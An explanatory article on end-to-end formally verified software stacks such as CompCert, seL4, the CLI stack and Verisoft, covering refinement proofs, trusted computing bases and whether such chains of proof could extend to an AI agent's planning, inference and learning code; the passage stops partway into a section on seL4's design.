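# End-to-end verified software stacks and whether such proofs could cover an AI agent's code

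## What a proof from specification to machine code consists of

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to establish that a program or circuit behaves as its designers require. A proof can cover all of a system's inputs, even if there are infinitely many, whereas testing runs the system on only some of them. For much of the field's history, people proved properties of source code, which processors do not run directly. A compiler translates the source code, an operating system loads and schedules the result, and a chip executes it. A fault in any of these can make the running program violate a property proved about its source code.

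An end-to-end verified software stack closes that gap with a chain of proofs connecting a high-level description of what the system should do to the assembly or machine code that does it. The best-known examples are CompCert, a compiler for the language C; seL4, an operating system kernel (the part that controls the hardware and keeps programs apart); and CakeML, an implementation of a functional programming language. Their developers wrote the proofs in proof assistants, programs such as Rocq (formerly Coq), Isabelle/HOL, HOL4 or Lean that mechanically check every step. Whether such a chain could also cover an AI agent, a program that picks actions and learns from their results, depends on which proofs make up the chain and on the assumptions behind each one.

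### Behaviours and refinement

Proving anything about a program requires a mathematical definition of what happens when it runs. An operational semantics provides this by defining the states a program can be in (the contents of memory, the current position in the code) and the steps that lead from one state to the next. Some steps produce visible events, such as a character sent to a screen. *A formally verified compiler back-end* (Leroy, 2009), the central article on CompCert, defines three possible outcomes of a run. The program stops with an exit code, runs forever, or "goes wrong", meaning it reaches a state from which the semantics defines no next step. Each outcome, together with the events produced along the way, is a behaviour of the program. Going wrong is the formal counterpart of what C programmers call undefined behaviour, such as a division by zero or a read past the end of an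 array, where the language definition places no requirement on what happens.

A specification is a formal statement of which behaviours a program may have. A program C *refines* a specification A when every behaviour of C is also a behaviour of A:

Beh(C) ⊆ Beh(A)

The relation is inclusion rather than equality because specifications usually leave choices open. The C standard permits several orders of evaluation, and a compiler picks one. Leroy loosens the relation further. If a source program divides by zero and never uses the quotient, an optimiser may delete the division, and the compiled program then keeps running where the source program got stuck. Plain inclusion would forbid this. Semantic preservation, the property that a compiler proof establishes, is therefore conditional. If the source program cannot go wrong, then every behaviour of the compiled code is a behaviour of the source.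 The condition needs a separate proof for each program.

Refinements compose. If C refines B and B refines A, then any behaviour of C is a behaviour of B and hence of A, so C refines A. The conditional version composes too. If A cannot go wrong and B refines A, then B cannot go wrong either, because every behaviour of B is a behaviour of A. This satisfies the condition for the refinement from B to C. A long chain of proofs therefore yields a single theorem relating its two ends, without mentioning intermediate levels such as B.

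The proofs can be combined only if B is the same mathematical object in both. Say one team proves that B₁ refines A and another proves that C refines B₂, where B₁ and B₂ are slightly different formalizations of the same source language. Both theorems are true, but together they imply nothing about how C relates to A. *Integration Verification Across Software and Hardware for a Simple Embedded System* (Erbsen, Gruetter and colleagues, 2021) describes a class of bugs that arise at interfaces where the developers of adjacent layers make subtly different assumptions.

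### Simulation

The usual way to prove refinement is by simulation, which means defining a relation between the states of the two programs and showing that running them preserves it. The programs' initial states must be related. From related states, the second program must be able to match each step of the first, producing the same visible events and ending in a related state. Related final states must give the same result. Induction on the length of the run then extends the match from single steps to whole runs, so the proof doesn't need to list the programs' behaviours.

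In the simplest form of simulation proof, each step of one program matches exactly one step of the other. But compilers delete and insert steps, so most proofs let a step match several steps or none. These proofs also need a quantity that shrinks whenever a step matches none and cannot shrink forever. Otherwise, a program that loops forever without observable effects would count as matching one that takes no steps.

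A backward simulation matches each step of the concrete program to a step of the abstract one, which proves refinement directly. A forward simulation starts from the abstract program and finds matching concrete steps. Leroy observes that forward proofs are generally easier but less informative, since the compiled code might have other, undesirable behaviours that the proof doesn't cover. Forward simulation is enough, however, if the source program cannot go wrong and the compiled code is deterministic. If the source program has a behaviour b, forward simulation shows that the compiled code has b too. Because the compiled code is deterministic, b is its only behaviour, and the source allows b. Leroy proved the CompCert back-end correct this way, with a separate and rather easy proof that single-threaded assembly code is deterministic when its environment is.

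### An example: returning a maximal action

Suppose an agent has assigned integer values v₀, …, v_{N−1} to its N possible actions. The specification requires the program to return any k with 0 ≤ k < N such that v_j ≤ v_k for every action j. For the values (3, 7, 7, 2), it allows two answers, 1 and 2. Here is a C function meant to refine this specification.

```
int best(int *q, int n) {
  int b = 0;
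  int i = 1;
  while (i < n) {
    if (q[i] > q[b]) b = i;
    i = i + 1;
  }
  return b;
}
```

The function returns the index of the first maximum, here 1, so its set of possible results, {1}, is a subset of the set the specification allows, {1, 2}. *FoVeOOS'11 Competition*, a solution to a contest problem by the French research group Toccata, closes in on the maximum from both ends of the array and returns 2 for these four values. Both programs correctly refine the specification, though neither refines the other.

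The proof rests on a loop invariant, a property that holds every time execution reaches the top of the loop:

1 ≤ i ≤ n, and 0 ≤ b < i, and q[j] ≤ q[b] for every j with 0 ≤ j < i

Before the first pass, i = 1 and b = 0, and the only j to consider is 0 itself. A pass preserves the property. If q[i] > q[b], then q[i] exceeds everything seen so far, and i is the right new value for b; if not, the old b still serves. The loop exits when i = n, at which point the invariant covers the whole array. It does exit, because n − i falls by one on each pass. (To show that b is the *first* maximum one would add that q[j] < q[b] for every j < b. The refinement proof has no use for this.)

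Viewed as a transition system, the specification has a starting state that holds the values and a single step from there to any allowed answer. A state of the C program at the top of the loop is related to that starting state when n = N, each cell q[j] holds v_j, and the invariant is true. Each pass of the loop matches no abstract step and reduces n − i. The return matches the one abstract step, with k = b, and the invariant at exit guarantees that b is an allowed answer. The simulation has to be backward because a forward proof would require the code to match the specification's step to the answer 2, which the code never returns.

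The relation adds side conditions that the mathematical specification did not need. N and every value must fit into a C integer, which in the usual 32-bit type can be at most 2³¹ − 1 (2,147,483,647). N must be at least 1, because with no actions there is no maximal one, yet the function would still return 0. And q must point to n readable cells. The contest problem also gains a condition in C. Toccata's solution in an idealised language requires only a non-empty array, while the C version by Marché, in *FoVeOOS'11 Competition*, also requires a valid memory range. Under these conditions the invariant also shows that the function cannot go wrong, which a compiler's theorem requires before it applies, since both reads fall inside the array and i + 1 never exceeds n.

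The chain of proofs breaks if the programmer writes the test as q[i] − q[b] > 0. Over the mathematical integers this test is equivalent to the original, so a proof in a model with unbounded integers still goes through. But if q[i] is 2,000,000,000 and q[b] is −2,000,000,000, their difference does not fit into 32 bits. Signed overflow is undefined behaviour in C, so semantic preservation gives no guarantee here. On a processor whose subtraction wraps around, the result is −294,967,296, and the function returns the worse action. The proofs about the source and the compiler are both valid, but they cannot be combined because they concern two different Bs.

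### Three ways to obtain a link

The most direct way to extend a proof about source code to the compiled code is to prove the compiler correct once. In Leroy's definition, a verified compiler comes with a proof that, for every source program S, if compilation succeeds and produces C, then C preserves the semantics of S. Leroy notes that a compiler that rejected every program would satisfy this definition. Whether the compiler accepts the programs people care about is a matter for testing.

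Translation validation leaves the translator unproved and compares each output with its input. No algorithm can decide in general whether two programs behave alike, so a sound validator must sometimes reject a correct translation. The validator might also be faulty, but if it is proved correct, it and the unproved compiler together give as strong a guarantee as a verified compiler. This takes less work when the validator is the smaller program. Leroy proved most compiler passes directly and used validation for a few heuristics, including the graph colouring that assigns variables to registers. For seL4, an automatic tool checks the compiled kernel against its C code, so that, according to Trustworthy Systems' *The Proof*, nobody has to trust the compiler or the linker.

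A verified checker applies the same idea to answers instead of translations. A small proved program accepts or rejects what a large unproved one produces. Myreen (2021), in *The CakeML Project's Quest for Ever Stronger Correctness Theorems*, lists checkers for vote counts, for bounds on floating-point error, and for the certificates of SAT solvers, programs that search for a way to make a logical formula true. In the example above, an unproved search could propose k and a checker could confirm that v_j ≤ v_k for every j. Checkers are useful when answers are hard to find but easy to check. There is no benefit for a plain array, because checking k takes about as long as the scan that finds it.

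A checker may also enforce much less than full correctness. *Automated Formal Verification of a Software Fault Isolation System* (2025) concerns a system that lets a browser run downloaded machine code from an untrusted compiler, after a check that each instruction respects the limits on memory access. A program that passes this check can still compute the wrong results. Validators and checkers can also refuse an output and leave the user with no answer, a problem that a proved translator largely avoids. A compiler can stop with an error message after a refusal, but an agent in the middle of a task needs a safe fallback, which must also be specified.

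### What remains trusted

The trusted computing base is everything unproved that must be correct for the theorem to hold of the running system. Lööw (2019), in *Building Verified Hardware and Verified Stacks in HOL*, explains that it can never be empty because a proof assistant handles only mathematical objects, whereas a chip is physical and a designer's intention is an idea in their head. No proof can therefore establish that the formal model fits the chip or that the formal specification fits the intention. In a doctoral thesis of the same title, Lööw (2021) counts three items in the trusted base of a verified stack: the top specification, the bottom specification and the proof assistant. The layers between the two specifications add nothing to it, regardless of their number or complexity.

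The specification, at the top of the proof, is easier to get wrong than it looks. In *Exercise*, Wang (2019) has students verify a loop that finds the maximum of an array, much like the one above. The specification requires only that the result be at least as large as every element, so a program that returned the largest representable integer without looking at the array would satisfy it.

In *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026) proved a theorem about the compiled bytes of xv6, a small Unix-like kernel, so the compiler is not in the trusted base. The trusted base still includes the Rocq proof checker and a detailed model of a computer with RISC-V processors, memory and devices. The theorem implies that if a user types "echo hello world", the system can output only "hello world" or one of several listed errors. It also allows the system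 to output nothing, because it is a safety property, which excludes bad outputs, and not a liveness property, which would require a good output to eventually arrive. Kaashoek and Zeldovich cite a run in an emulator as evidence that the system does respond.

### The CLI stack and Verisoft

The idea of proving the whole chain is older than any of the systems in wide use. In *Toward Verified Execution Environments*, Bevier, Hunt and Young (1987) complained of a "considerable assurance gap" between a specified system and compiled code on real hardware, even after the source had been verified. Two years later the three, with J Moore, published the CLI stack, named after their company, Computational Logic, Inc. According to the University of Texas at Austin, it had four verified components, all checked with the prover Nqthm. Hunt designed a 32-bit processor, the FM8502, down to its logic gates.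 Moore wrote an assembler, linker and loader for an assembly language called Piton, and Young wrote a compiler for a small relative of Pascal. Bevier wrote a kernel and proved, in *Kit* (1989), that it provides a fixed number of communicating processes, with scheduling, error handling, message passing and an interface to devices. One could compile, assemble, link, load and run a high-level program on the gate-level machine, with a proof that it behaved as the high-level language's semantics prescribed.

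Commercial tools could not fabricate the FM8502, the stack's gate-level machine, partly because some gates in its design drove unrealistically many others. In 1991 Hunt and Bishop Brock designed and verified a successor, the FM9001, which was fabricated, and Moore rewrote the code generators for it and proved them correct again. The rest of the stack could then move to the FM9001, as composition is supposed to make possible. Matthew Wilding wrote a program for it that plays Nim and wins whenever the starting position allows. Wilding reported that nobody had tested the chip, the Piton compiler or the program in the conventional way, and that each worked the first time.

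Verisoft, a German project that ran from 2003 to 2010, tried to verify something closer to an ordinary computer. In *Balancing the Load*, Alkassar, Hillebrand and colleagues describe its "academic system", a machine for writing, signing and sending email. Its layers run from a processor called VAMP through a microkernel and a simple operating system to the mail program. Most of the code is in C0, a restricted C without pointer arithmetic or unions. Programmers reasoned about the code in a convenient high-level logic, and transfer theorems carried the results down through more detailed semantics to assembly code, the instruction set and the gates.

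Verisoft mainly added to the CLI stack a more realistic architecture and devices that run at the same time as the processor, such as a hard disk that finishes its work at an unpredictable time. The theorems therefore needed more side conditions. For example, the theorem about the disk driver assumes that the program's stack will not run into its heap, a collision that cannot happen in an idealised language with unlimited memory. Alkassar and colleagues count 12,267 lemmas and 244,535 proof steps for the layers up to just below the microkernel, and they acknowledge that they carried only a couple of properties all the way down the stack during the project.

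Both projects built their own processors, which made the proofs more feasible but less useful. Erbsen and colleagues fault the earlier stacks for simplified instruction sets, restricted interaction and unrealistic input and output. A theorem about the FM9001 or VAMP doesn't apply to software that must run on a commercial chip, and a simple processor lacks much of what makes commercial ones hard to model. CompCert, seL4 and CakeML instead targeted existing processors. At first, their proofs stopped at or above the instruction set, leaving the hardware in the trusted base.

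### The parts of an agent that a chain would have to cover

The function that returns a maximal action is planning code, the part of an agent that chooses actions given a model of the world and a measure of value. In a working agent, it may search over many future steps instead of doing one scan.

The values come from inference code, which computes a trained network's output from its input and weights. They are floating-point numbers, which can include the special value "not a number" (NaN), the result of operations such as zero divided by zero. Any test of the form x > y is false when either side is NaN. If q[0] is NaN, the scan never moves off action 0, whatever the other values are. Linking inference to planning therefore requires either a proof that NaN cannot occur or a check that catches it.

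The learning update changes the agent's weights based on experience. Weights are data, so a theorem about the inference code can hold for all possible weights and remain true after every update. Because it is that general, the theorem does not establish what the agent will do with any particular weights. One can also prove that the update code implements its formula, but proving that the formula improves the agent requires a separate theorem, with assumptions about the environment in which the agent learns.

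The runtime sits beneath these parts, managing memory and calling numerical libraries. The kernel has to keep other programs from overwriting the array after inference fills it and before planning reads it. The lowest layer is the hardware, which for a large network is usually graphics processors or other accelerators, whose instruction sets would need their own formal models.

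## The CompCert C compiler, from 2005

CompCert translates C into assembly code for PowerPC, ARM, x86 and RISC-V processors. Xavier Leroy began it around 2005 at Inria, the French national research institute for computing. According to the project's news page, the first public release came out in March 2008 and version 3.17 in February 2026. The German company AbsInt has sold and supported the compiler under licence since 2014.

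The first compiler proof, published in 1967, covered only the translation of arithmetic expressions. Leroy wanted a verified compiler that makers of critical software could use, so it had to accept most of C, target a processor common in aircraft (at first the PowerPC), and produce reasonably fast code.

### The semantic preservation theorem

Write S ⇓ B when program S can run with behaviour B. CompCert's behaviours are converges(t, n), diverges(T) and goeswrong(t), where n is an exit code and t and T are traces, the sequences of visible events up to that point. An event is a call to the outside world with its arguments and result, or an access to a volatile variable, which may stand for a device. In Leroy, in *Formal verification of a realistic compiler* (2009), the property that the compiler should have comes to this:

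Comp(S) = OK(C) ∧ Safe(S) ⟹ ∀B, (C ⇓ B ⟹ S ⇓ B)

This is the conditional refinement described in the previous section. If compilation succeeds and S cannot go wrong, C does only what S may do.

The current theorem has no safety condition. According to the CompCert manual, whenever compilation succeeds, the behaviour of C "improves on" one that S allows:

Comp(S) = OK(C) ∧ C ⇓ B′ ⟹ ∃B, S ⇓ B and B′ improves on B

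AbsInt's *The structure of CompCert* explains that B′ improves on B if the two are identical, or if B′ replaces undefined behaviour in B with something more defined. For a safe program, B′ must be identical to B, so the older statement follows. For an unsafe program, the guarantee is weak. AbsInt's example declares an array t of two elements and assigns 1 to t[2], which is one place past the end. The assembly code does not check array bounds, so the write may land in unused padding and the program may end normally. The write may instead overwrite the function's return address, and the processor then continues at address 1. An optimiser may also delete the assignment because nothing reads t. The theorem allows all three results.

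The side conditions on the function `best` in the previous section exclude such cases. But the theorem is about the visible events of whole programs, so it covers the index that `best` returns only if the program outputs it or uses it as an exit code. Execution time and memory use do not count as observable, so code that produces the right output after its deadline still satisfies the theorem.

### From CompCert C to assembly

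The manual describes 15 passes through 8 intermediate languages. The commented source of version 3.16, CompCert (2025), has a table of 20 passes, each with its own proof file, through the same 8 languages. CompCert has so many intermediate languages because a small variation on a language was easier to reason about as a separate language. Leroy considers its compiler technology unremarkable, textbook material from the early 1990s.

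The function `best` shows what the passes do. Its source form is a tree in CompCert C, the project's formal version of C. The first pass produces Clight, a simpler C in which expressions have no side effects and evaluation order is fixed. `best` hardly changes here, but an expression such as `q[i++]` would become two statements. A second pass takes `b` and `i` out of memory, since the program never uses their addresses. Two more passes, by way of a language called C#minor, make address arithmetic explicit, reduce every kind of loop to an infinite loop with exits, and put the remaining local variables on the stack. The result is Cminor, the last language that does not depend on the processor. In an informal notation, with 32-bit addresses, the body of `best` is now:

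```
b = 0;
i = 1;
block { loop {
  if (i >= n) exit(0);
  if (int32[q + i*4] > int32[q + b*4]) b = i;
  i = i + 1;
} }
return b;
```

Here `exit(0)` leaves the enclosing block, as `break` leaves a loop in C.

Instruction selection then looks for operations that the target processor can combine. An x86 load, for example, can compute q + 4·i itself. The next pass produces RTL (register transfer language), a graph whose nodes each hold one instruction and name their successors. RTL has an unlimited supply of variables, which compiler writers call pseudo-registers:

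```
L1: if i < n          then L2 else L7
L2: x = int32[q + 4*i]     then L3
L3: y = int32[q + 4*b]     then L4
L4: if x > y          then L5 else L6
L5: b = i                  then L6
L6: i = i + 1              then L1
L7: return b
```

Most optimisations take RTL code and produce RTL code. They copy small functions into their callers, replace computations on known constants with their results, reuse values already computed, and delete instructions whose results are never used. Register allocation then produces LTL, in which each pseudo-register has been replaced by a hardware register or a stack slot. The remaining passes flatten the control-flow graph into a list (Linear), lay out each function's stack frame (Mach) and emit instructions in Asm, the formal assembly language. Asm has five versions, for PowerPC, 32-bit ARM, 64-bit ARM, x86 and RISC-V.

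### Memory as separate blocks

All of these languages share a memory model, in which memory is a collection of blocks, each with fixed bounds. A pointer is a pair (β, δ) of a block and a byte offset within it. The four memory operations are allocating a block, freeing a block, loading a value and storing a value. A load or store outside a block's bounds fails, and the program then goes wrong. For example, if `q` points to the start of a block of 4N bytes, loading `q[i]` reads at offset 4i, and loading `q[N]` fails because the block ends at offset 4N.

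Many of the proofs depend on Leroy's law for a load that follows a store. After a program stores v at offset δ in block β, a load of the same size from the same place returns v, truncated or extended to fit the type. A load from another block, or from bytes that do not overlap, returns what it would have returned before the store. Any other load, such as one that reads half of v, returns the special value undef. Version 1.7 refined the memory model in 2010 but kept the blocks and offsets.

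Separate blocks make optimisations easier to prove correct, since a store into one array cannot alter another. They also hide the fact that a real processor has one flat range of addresses, where each stack frame sits just below the previous one. Allocation never fails in the model, so a compiled program cannot run out of stack there, as it can on real hardware. Monniaux and Boulmé, in a study of what CompCert's users must still trust, point out that C's allocation function `malloc` can also succeed every time in the model. An optimisation could in theory use this to delete a program's check for a failed allocation, though they know of none in CompCert that does.

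### Register allocation, and why CompCert validates it

Two pseudo-registers can share a hardware register only if the program never needs both values at once. The compiler first works backwards through the code to compute which pseudo-registers are live at each node, meaning that some later instruction may read their current value. If {q, n, b, i} are live after L5, then {q, n, i} are live before it, because L5 reads `i` and overwrites `b`. At L4 all six pseudo-registers are live, so they need six different locations. The compiler records such conflicts as edges of a graph, then colours the graph by assigning each pseudo-register r a location φ(r) different from those of its neighbours.

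Finding a good colouring is a hard search problem (NP-hard). CompCert used a heuristic by George and Appel that was difficult to prove correct, so Leroy's team wrote it in ordinary OCaml without a proof. A small proved function then checks that neighbours in the graph have different locations, that no pseudo-register occupies a hardware register it conflicts with, and that integers and floating-point numbers are in registers of the right kind. These checks take one comparison per edge or node. If any check fails, compilation stops, and the theorem still holds because it covers only successful compilations. Version 2.0, in 2013, introduced a new allocator whose results are also checked afterwards.

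Leroy notes that when an optimisation pass stays within one language, a failed check need not stop compilation, because the compiler can keep the code from before the pass. Register allocation translates RTL to LTL, so the next pass cannot use the old code.

The colouring checks support a simulation proof in which every step of the original program matches exactly one step of the new one. The relation between states requires the same position in the graph, the same memory, and

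R(r) = R′(φ(r)) for every pseudo-register r that is live at this point

where R and R′ hold the two programs' register contents. The word "live" matters. Just before L5 the old value of `b` is dead, and its location may contain anything. Had the relation demanded equality for all pseudo-registers, no two with different values could ever share a location. Leroy remarks that the textbook rules for liveness and for building the graph turn out to be the minimal conditions that make this proof go through.

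### Branch tunnelling and the measure

In the 2009 version, register allocation also replaced each useless instruction with a no-op, which only passes control to its successor, so the original and new programs still matched step for step. A later pass, branch tunnelling, redirects jumps to skip the no-ops, so the original program takes steps that have no counterpart in the new one.

Suppose L5 had assigned to a variable that nobody reads. Allocation would make L5 a no-op leading to L6, and tunnelling would send the branch at L4 straight to L6. In general, let D(l) be the node reached from l by following no-ops. The proof relates an original state at l to a new state at D(l) with the same registers and memory. A step of the original then falls under one of two diagrams:

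```
both programs step              only the original steps

s1 ----- ~ ----- s2             s1 ----- ~ ----- s2
|                |              |               /
| t              | t            | no event     /
v                v              v             /
s1' ---- ~ ----- s2'            s1' --- ~ ---

                                required: |s1'| < |s1|
```

The sign ~ stands for the relation between states, and t for the events of the step. The measure |s1| is the number of no-ops from l to D(l), which is 1 at L5 and 0 after the step to L6.

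Without the measure, one could prove a wrong optimiser correct. For example, the C loop `while (1);` compiles to a no-op that leads back to itself, so it runs forever. An optimiser might replace the loop with a state that has no next step, and each step of the original would still end in a state related to that one. Semanticists call it infinite stuttering when the original keeps taking steps like this and the optimised program takes none. With the measure, the proof fails because the measure would have to decrease at each step, but the state stays the same. A correct tunnelling pass therefore has to leave at least one no-op in every such loop.

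### What lies outside the theorem

CompCert's theorem covers compilation from the typed syntax tree of a CompCert C program to the syntax tree of an Asm program. Of the earlier steps, the parser has had a proof since 2014 and the type checker since 2015, but elaboration, the step between them, has none. By the manual's estimate, about 90% of the compiler's algorithms are proved, including every optimisation.

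For some of the unverified parts, correctness is hard even to define. Leroy asks what a program's text could mean, other than what the tree that the parser builds from it means. Other parts were lower priorities, and the verified part has grown over time. Version 1.8 (2010) added side effects inside expressions, and version 3.10 (2021) added bit fields, which pack several small values into one machine word.

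*The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler* (Monniaux and Boulmé, 2022) reviews everything that CompCert relies on but its proofs do not cover, and the errors found there.

| Trusted part | Its role | Errors they report |
|---|---|---|
| Preprocessing | An external program expands macros and inserts header files | None |
| Elaboration | Simplifies the parsed tree and adds types | `sizeof(t)` measured a global array `t` instead of the local `t` declared just before it |
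| Model of C | Fixes what each C construct means | Writing a bit field in an uninitialised word gave an undefined value |
| Expansion of pseudo-instructions | OCaml code turns stack-frame allocation, block copies and jump tables into real instructions | Block copies were silently wrong on four architectures in some cases |
| Assembly printing | Writes each instruction as text | Some fused multiply-add instructions had their operands in the wrong order |
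| Assembling and linking | An external toolchain, such as GCC's, builds the executable | None |
| Extraction to OCaml | Turns the Rocq functions into a program, which the OCaml compiler then compiles | None known to cause wrong output |
| Model of the processor | Fixes what each Asm instruction does | Lists of overwritten registers were incomplete on three architectures |
| Rocq | Checks the proofs | About one critical bug a year, unlikely to affect CompCert by accident |

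The errors in the processor model had done no harm when developers found them. Some pseudo-instructions use a spare register for intermediate results, and the formal description did not list that register as overwritten. CompCert happened never to keep anything important there. But one of these registers holds a function's return address, and a common optimisation skips saving that address in functions that call no others. Monniaux and Boulmé observe that if someone had added this optimisation to the 64-bit ARM or RISC-V versions, every proof would have succeeded and the compiler would have produced wrong code.

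The theorem also assumes that CompCert compiles the whole program. Since version 2.7 (2016), the proof has covered files compiled separately and then linked, but not functions from another compiler. Those functions might, for instance, leave arbitrary data in the upper half of a 64-bit register that holds a 32-bit number. The proof also does not establish that CompCert's model of C agrees with the one that another project used for its own proofs, an objection that seL4's lead designer has raised.

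Monniaux and Boulmé found no error in the verified parts. Most of the errors they found were in the final stage, where OCaml code expands and prints instructions, and they recommend systematically testing every case there. They also think researchers worry too much about extraction and logical axioms, where nobody has found a miscompilation. To check the assembler and linker, AbsInt sells a separate tool, Valex, which disassembles the executable and compares it with CompCert's Asm tree. According to AbsInt, Valex supports only PowerPC executables from two toolchains.

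### The 2011 Csmith study

The best independent evidence about CompCert comes from a study that looked for bugs in C compilers generally, *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2011). The study used Csmith, a 40,000-line program that generates random C programs. A test harness compiles each one with several compilers, runs the results and compares checksums of the program's global variables. When the checksums differ, at least one compiler is wrong, and with three or more compilers a majority vote suggests which.

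The comparison works only if the test program has a single meaning. The C99 standard lists 191 kinds of undefined behaviour and 52 kinds of unspecified behaviour, for which correct compilers may produce different results. Csmith avoids them by analysing each program while generating it and by inserting run-time checks, for example around additions that might overflow. Its programs therefore also meet the condition for CompCert's theorem to be informative.

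Over three years, Yang and colleagues reported more than 325 previously unknown compiler bugs. Every compiler they tested crashed on some valid programs and silently miscompiled others. The version of GCC in one Ubuntu release miscompiled a comparison of 1 with 255 at all optimisation levels.

At first, Csmith found errors in CompCert too, in unproved parts of the compiler, and these led to silently wrong code. But it found none of the optimisation bugs that turned up in all the other compilers, and about six CPU-years of testing found no wrong-code errors in the development version of early 2011.

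That is strong evidence that the proved passes are correct for the kinds of programs Csmith could generate. At the time, those programs had no floating-point arithmetic, dynamic memory allocation, recursion, unions or function pointers. Later random testing has found more errors outside the proofs. In a fork of CompCert for the Kalray KVX processor, it revealed that the printer wrote "and" for the rare instruction "nand".

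### Effort, size and speed

According to the first published figures, from 2009, CompCert took about 3 person-years and 42,000 lines of Rocq, excluding comments and blank lines. It compiled Clight to PowerPC in 14 passes. The compiler's algorithms made up 14% of the lines and the language definitions 10%. The other 76% was proof, more than five lines for each line of the algorithms. Each pass took between 1,500 and 3,000 lines, and shared foundations such as machine arithmetic and the memory model took about 10,000.

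By 2011, the verified part of the compiler began at CompCert C, and *Verifying a compiler* (Leroy, 2011) put the development at 50,000 lines and 4 person-years. AbsInt's account gives 100,000 lines and 6 person-years. That account draws on a January 2018 article, so it predates the 64-bit ARM version of 2019 and the proofs about bit fields, and the development is presumably larger now.

These totals don't seem to include the work of developing Rocq or industrial certification. With that caveat, they are the human baseline for comparison with the 2026 port of CompCert to the proof assistant Lean.

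Users give up some program speed in exchange for the proof. In Leroy's 2009 tests on a PowerPC, CompCert's code ran more than twice as fast as GCC 4.0.1's unoptimised code, but on average 7% slower than GCC's code at optimisation level 1 and 12% slower than at level 2. The current manual reports a similar result for 64-bit ARM, where CompCert's code is about 10% slower than GCC 11's at level 1. AbsInt's *Formally verified compilation* puts the loss against level 3 at 20% on typical embedded processors. CompCert does not yet optimise loops, and the manual warns of lower performance on programs with many matrix computations, which make up most of the work in a neural network.

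GCC's best optimisation level may be the wrong comparison for critical software. Leroy describes developers who switch off all optimisations and review the assembly code by hand because they cannot trust the compiler. CompCert produces faster code than that practice does. The engine maker MTU Friedrichshafen reported about 28% less processor load with CompCert than with its conventional compiler, based on bounds on worst-case execution time.

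### Certification for the ATR 42 and 72

MTU had CompCert qualified in 2017 for a nuclear-energy project. In March 2026 the CompCert project announced that the compiler had passed qualification for the Multi-Function Computer New Generation, an onboard computer of the ATR 42 and 72 turboprop airliners. AbsInt did the qualification work with guidance from Airbus, and the CompCert project called it a huge effort.

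The relevant rules are DO-178C, the standard by which authorities assess airborne software, and its companions DO-333 on formal methods and DO-330 on the qualification of tools. Among other objectives, a manufacturer must show that properties verified on the source code still hold of the object code, the machine code that the compiler and assembler produce. It normally shows much of this by testing the object code. According to AbsInt's statement *Successful qualification of CompCert*, carried in Aerospace Innovations' *Successful qualification of CompCert for the Multi-Function Computer New Generation*, using CompCert now counts towards that objective, even with optimisations switched on. This was the first time that a manufacturer could claim such credit for the compiler used on critical avionics software.

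Formal verification of the source can replace some of the tests that would otherwise show that the object code meets its low-level requirements and handles abnormal inputs. The manufacturer still has to formally verify the source, and this does not count as evidence that the requirements themselves are right.

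## The seL4 kernel, from 2009

A verified compiler does not protect a program from other programs on the same machine. That is the job of the operating system kernel, which runs in the processor's privileged mode, where a single bug can damage any part of memory. A group at NICTA, an Australian research institute, and UNSW Sydney wrote and verified a small kernel called seL4. According to the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 News*, the group removed the last "sorry" from the proof of its C code on 29 July 2009. (In the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL, "sorry" stands in for a missing proof.)

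seL4 is a microkernel, which leaves device drivers, file systems and networking to ordinary user programs. It provides threads, address spaces, messages between programs, and access control. A program can act on a thread, a memory page or a message channel only if it holds a *capability*, an unforgeable reference to the object together with a set of rights. Five of the six system calls require one. The sixth, yield, lets a thread give up the processor.

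### Three descriptions of the kernel

*Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel* (Klein, Andronick and colleagues, 2014) describes three versions of the kernel inside Isabelle/HOL. The abstract specification uses sets, functions and records to define the effect of every system call, down to the binary encoding of its arguments. The executable specification adds data structures and algorithms. The third is the C code, which a parser turns into a formal model.

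The executable specification began as a prototype in Haskell, a functional programming language. Developers could run user programs on the prototype with a hardware simulator, and a tool translated the prototype into Isabelle. They then rewrote the prototype in C by hand, in about two person-months, because Haskell's runtime is much larger than the kernel and its garbage collection is unsuitable for real-time systems. An error in the translation from Haskell to Isabelle would not invalidate the proofs, since they concern only the Isabelle version and the C code.

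When a thread yields, the kernel has to choose which thread runs next. The abstract specification, in informal notation, leaves this choice almost entirely open:

```
choose any t in {runnable threads}; switch to t
OR
switch to the idle thread
```

The executable specification turns it into a search through one queue per priority:

```
for prio from highest to lowest:
  for t in queue(prio):
    if t is runnable: switch to t; stop
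    else: remove t from queue(prio)
switch to the idle thread
```

Suppose thread A has priority 200 and is waiting for a message. Threads B and C have priority 100 and are ready to run, with B at the front of their queue. The abstract specification allows the scheduler to pick B, C or the idle thread, while the executable specification allows only B. In the executable specification, the scheduler may first find A in the queue for priority 200 and remove it, because this version of the kernel left waiting threads in their queues to save time. The C code also picks B. It stores the queues in an array called `ksReadyQueues` and the threads as records linked by pointers. Each record has a flag for whether its thread is in a queue.

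Klein and colleagues proved that the executable specification refines the abstract one and that the C code refines the executable one. The C code therefore refines the abstract specification. Both proofs use backward simulation, which Klein and colleagues call forward simulation. Each step is a complete run of the kernel, from entry to return. Between steps in the model, user programs can change any memory they can access in any way, so the theorem also covers malicious programs. The proofs also show that the kernel never crashes and that every system call terminates.

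The theorem about the abstract specification guarantees little about yield, because a kernel that always switched to the idle thread would satisfy that part of the specification. Anyone who relies on priorities needs the theorem about the executable specification instead. Sison (2026) points out in *Two interfaces for seL4 kernel verification* that no one has yet proved that the abstract specification matches the reference manual's description of the system calls.

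### Invariants

The proof can match the queue search with a choice from the set of runnable threads only if every queue entry points to a real thread. This condition is an invariant, like the loop invariant for `best`, but it applies to the whole kernel. Someone who adds an invariant about queues has to prove that no other function can break it, including functions unrelated to scheduling.

Klein and colleagues proved over 150 invariants. Some are simple: no kernel object lies at address 0, objects do not overlap, and only the idle thread is ever in the idle state. Others justify leaving out a check. For instance, before the kernel reuses a region of memory, it must ensure that no references to the old objects there remain. Searching the whole memory would take too long, so the kernel uses a tree that records which capability came from which, and checks with one pointer comparison that the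 region's own capability has no children.

Checking that the region's capability has no descendants is enough because of three invariants. Any object that still refers to others has a capability pointing to it, and any capability to an object in the region must be a descendant of the region's capability. So if there are no descendants, no object in the region refers to any other. The third invariant is that references are symmetric: if x refers to y, then x can be reached from y. Nothing therefore refers to the objects in the region, and the kernel can safely reuse the memory.

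In the first refinement, between the abstract and executable specifications, proving invariants took 80% of the effort and matching steps took the other 20%. The second refinement, down to C, required no invariants on the C code and only a few more on the executable specification. It took about 3 person-years, compared with 8 for the first.

### Design choices that made the proof feasible

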